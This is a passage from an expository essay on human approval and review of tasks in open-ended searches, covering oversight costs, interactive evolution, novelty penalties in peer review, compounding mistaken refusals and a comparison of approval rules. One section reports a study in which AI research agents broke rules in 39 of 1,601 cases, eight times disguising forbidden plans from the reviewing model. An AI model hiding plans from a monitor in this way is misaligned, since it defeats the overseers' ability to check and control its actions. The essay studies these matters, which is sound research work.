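Examples of danger therefore take more human time to collect as the search becomes safer, and also when the dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from, and watching that many would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggest sending the learner to look for disasters early on, so that the person sees many of them quickly. This suits a game, but it is a poor idea where the disasters are real.

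They also suggest calling the person back only when the learner nears danger or enters somewhere new, such as another room. That saves a lot of labour in a game with a fixed number of rooms, but much less in an open-ended search, which keeps entering new places if it is working. Whatever decides when to call the person must also catch every new kind of disaster, which the Blocker failed to do. Another of their suggestions, which suits software better, is for the system to hold back a doubtful action and send it to a person while the learner carries on.

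Robotics researchers are trying to automate more of the supervision that robots need. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems where people correct a learning robot, a person must still watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In its own system, a learned agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control, with human takeover as a last resort.

### When people choose instead of approving

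People can also steer a search by choosing which of its artifacts to develop, as Picbreeder's users did with images. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tried this in Lehman and Stanley's two mazes. A user looked at the paths of 12 robots and picked the promising ones. The user could then request simple variations on them, a short novelty search that started from them, or a search that moved them closer to the goal. Six people who already knew the field solved each maze five times. The table shows how many robots each method tried on average before one reached the goal.

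| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

On the hard maze, each person made about 32 choices per run, or one for every 230 robots. A run took less than seven minutes on average, including time spent waiting for the person, and was 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone. The successful networks were also simpler.

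The users could see the whole maze, but the robots could not. Woolley and Stanley included the third row of the table to answer this objection. It shows a search whose reward for following the correct route gave it the same information about the path, yet it needed more than three times as many robots as the users did. They argue that people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot making needless loops, which would be hard to write into a score. That seems plausible, but people can notice such signs only because they can see the maze on a screen and know roughly what a good path looks like. They may not have these advantages in a search for things nobody can foresee.

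The experiment shows that human involvement need not grow with the number of artifacts, as long as the machine explores between human choices. It provides little evidence about approval for safety, because none of the users had to spot a danger. Fatigue also limits the method. Woolley and Stanley cite a survey that found people usually stop after 10 to 20 generations.

Later work replaces the person with a trained model. In 2023, Li Ding, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced quality diversity through human feedback. People look at one artifact and say which of two others resembles it more. A model learns from these answers which differences people notice, and the search then collects artifacts that differ in those ways. People answer a limited number of questions, and the search can run for much longer than they could have watched it. But the model learns from artifacts people have seen,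 so like the Blocker it needs fresh answers when the search reaches new kinds. It also measures only difference, so judging danger would require separate questions.

### Good proposals that look bad

Refusing a good idea may harm discovery more than delaying it. The closest evidence comes from scientists who review research proposals, because they also judge a plan before anyone has carried it out.

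Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, changed how a medical school reviewed proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from its faculty and gave each a randomly assigned block of 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it, and they scored its likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical list, and the team calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

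Novel proposals scored lower. The estimated difference between the least and the most novel was 2.7 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). But scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Reviewers who had published on the disease also scored proposals about 0.4 points lower than those who had not, perhaps because experts see more of a plan's faults. So a search that sends each task to the person who knows its subject best may get the strictest reviews.

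Boudreau and colleagues could not observe how good the proposals were, and they say they cannot rule out that very novel ideas do worse on average. If so, the reviewers were partly right. But an open-ended search can tolerate a low average because it needs only a few of its attempts to lead to discoveries.

Other studies suggest that reviewers pay more attention to what might go wrong than to what might go right. In an experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored proposals after reading mock comments from other reviewers, and the risks described in the comments predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did. The blog post *How Payers Think?* (2020) quotes a working paper by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, who found in two field experiments that evaluators of early-stage proposals tend to focus on weaknesses.

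The penalty for novelty may shrink once the work exists. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. Teplitskiy cautions in a University of Michigan School of Information news item that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier, when it is much less certain that they will work. The study of manuscripts also leaves out projects that never got funding, since they don't produce any.

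But results do not always protect risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied which grants the US National Institutes of Health renewed. By each of four measures of risk, including how far investigators had moved from their earlier work, risky grants had markedly lower renewal rates. The gap was wider in newer areas of research and for novice investigators. The working paper has had no formal peer review. Azoulay and Greenblatt also compare grants after the fact, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

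### How refusals add up

Small error rates matter because discoveries come at the end of chains of tasks. If reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of harmless tasks, a discovery that requires ten tasks in a row remains reachable with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If five separate routes of that length lead to it, the chance that at least one remains open is 88%.

The five routes help this much only if the refusals are independent. Reviewers who dislike the same kind of idea wherever it appears may block all five at once. Reviewers who mark down the most novel proposals share this kind of error, and adding more reviewers like them won't average it out.

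Safety approval may avoid much of the problem, because a safety reviewer, unlike a grant panel, can accept any number of dull or unpromising tasks. But when a reviewer can't tell whether an unfamiliar task is dangerous, refusing it is easier, since people will notice a harmful approval but probably not a mistaken refusal. None of these studies measures how often that happens, because their reviewers judged merit and "risk" meant the chance that a project would fail.

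### A gate that demands surprise

A gate can also favour novelty. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built teams of AI agents that propose and test ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. In one experiment, they let an agent test a method only if a second model, which could search the web, rated the method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. This judge based its rating on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have thought of the method. An agent lost a turn if the judge rejected its proposal, but it could try again any number of times.

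The researchers tried this on two behaviours, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking. They compared the best method from each run with the gate to the best from a run without it.

| Behaviour | Novelty score without the gate | With the gate | Score on the benchmarks | Result in a separate conversational audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | Better with the gate | Worse with the gate |
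| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | About the same | Much better with the gate |

With the gate, the winning methods were also more novel than experienced human researchers' ideas, which scored 36 and 41. Without it, the agents had explored narrowly. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. A gate that rejects obvious ideas pushes such a search toward ones it would otherwise skip.

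Human guidance at the start had less effect. In an experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. The team's methods were more varied at first than those of teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

The gate selected for surprise and did not check for danger. A safety gate may well favour less surprising tasks, because surprising ones are harder to certify. The evidence is also thin, since the experiment seems to consist of one run per behaviour, and the searches were directed and had fixed benchmarks. Still, it shows that every proposal can be checked before a search acts on it without making the search more conservative.

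The agents also needed approval before any training. A model read each method's code and rejected it if it broke rules such as the ban on using benchmark data. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited its method had to ask again. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 8 of these the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. A human reviewer might also face proposals written to get past them, and five minutes is little time to spot the deception.

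### Four rules for approval

A designer can require people to approve every task, only flagged tasks, or whole families of tasks, or can let tasks run and give people a veto afterwards. The table compares these rules for the search that proposes 1,000 tasks a day. The third row assumes that those tasks include 10 new families a day and that a reviewer spends an hour on each family.

| Rule | Reviewing hours a day | What waits | What it misses |
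|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every task | 83 | Every task | Dangers the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Approve flagged tasks | 4 | The flagged 5% | Dangers the program doesn't flag |
| Approve whole families | 10 | The first tasks in each family | Dangerous tasks in an approved family |
| Veto afterwards | Up to 83, less with sampling | Nothing | Harm done before the veto |

Reviewing every task protects against the widest range of dangers, but only if reviewers stay alert through 1,000 decisions a day. They could also wrongly refuse any task in a chain. Reviewing only flagged tasks concentrates delays and mistaken refusals on the tasks that look risky. If valuable discoveries depend on those tasks, the search loses more than we would expect from the 5% figure.

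Approving tasks by family requires families with clear boundaries. POET's obstacle courses have clear boundaries, because a reviewer can approve all stumps up to a certain height in one decision. Tasks written as code often lack them, and a small edit can turn a harmless task into a harmful one. Wrongly refusing a family also does much more damage than wrongly refusing one task. A reviewer who refused all stumps because one course looked dangerous would have removed the obstacle on which POET's crouching walker learned to stand up.

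Vetoing tasks after they enter the search doesn't delay it, and reviewers can judge what a task led to instead of guessing. They can also remove a dangerous task while keeping its harmless descendants. But a task can have many descendants by the time it is reviewed. If every task produces two new ones the next day and none after that, a task that waits five days for review has 62 descendants. If that task is dangerous, someone has to check which of them are dangerous too.

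Tasks that act on people, networks or laboratory equipment need approval beforehand, because a veto comes too late when the trial itself does the harm. Inside a sealed simulation, a veto combined with an output gate would hinder the search much less than prior approval.

Whichever rule a team chooses, it can estimate how often its reviewers refuse tasks by mistake. It could run a random sample of the refused tasks in a separate, sealed copy of the search, where the trials do no harm, and count how many prove harmless and lead to something useful. Otherwise, the reviewers would get no feedback on the tasks they refused.
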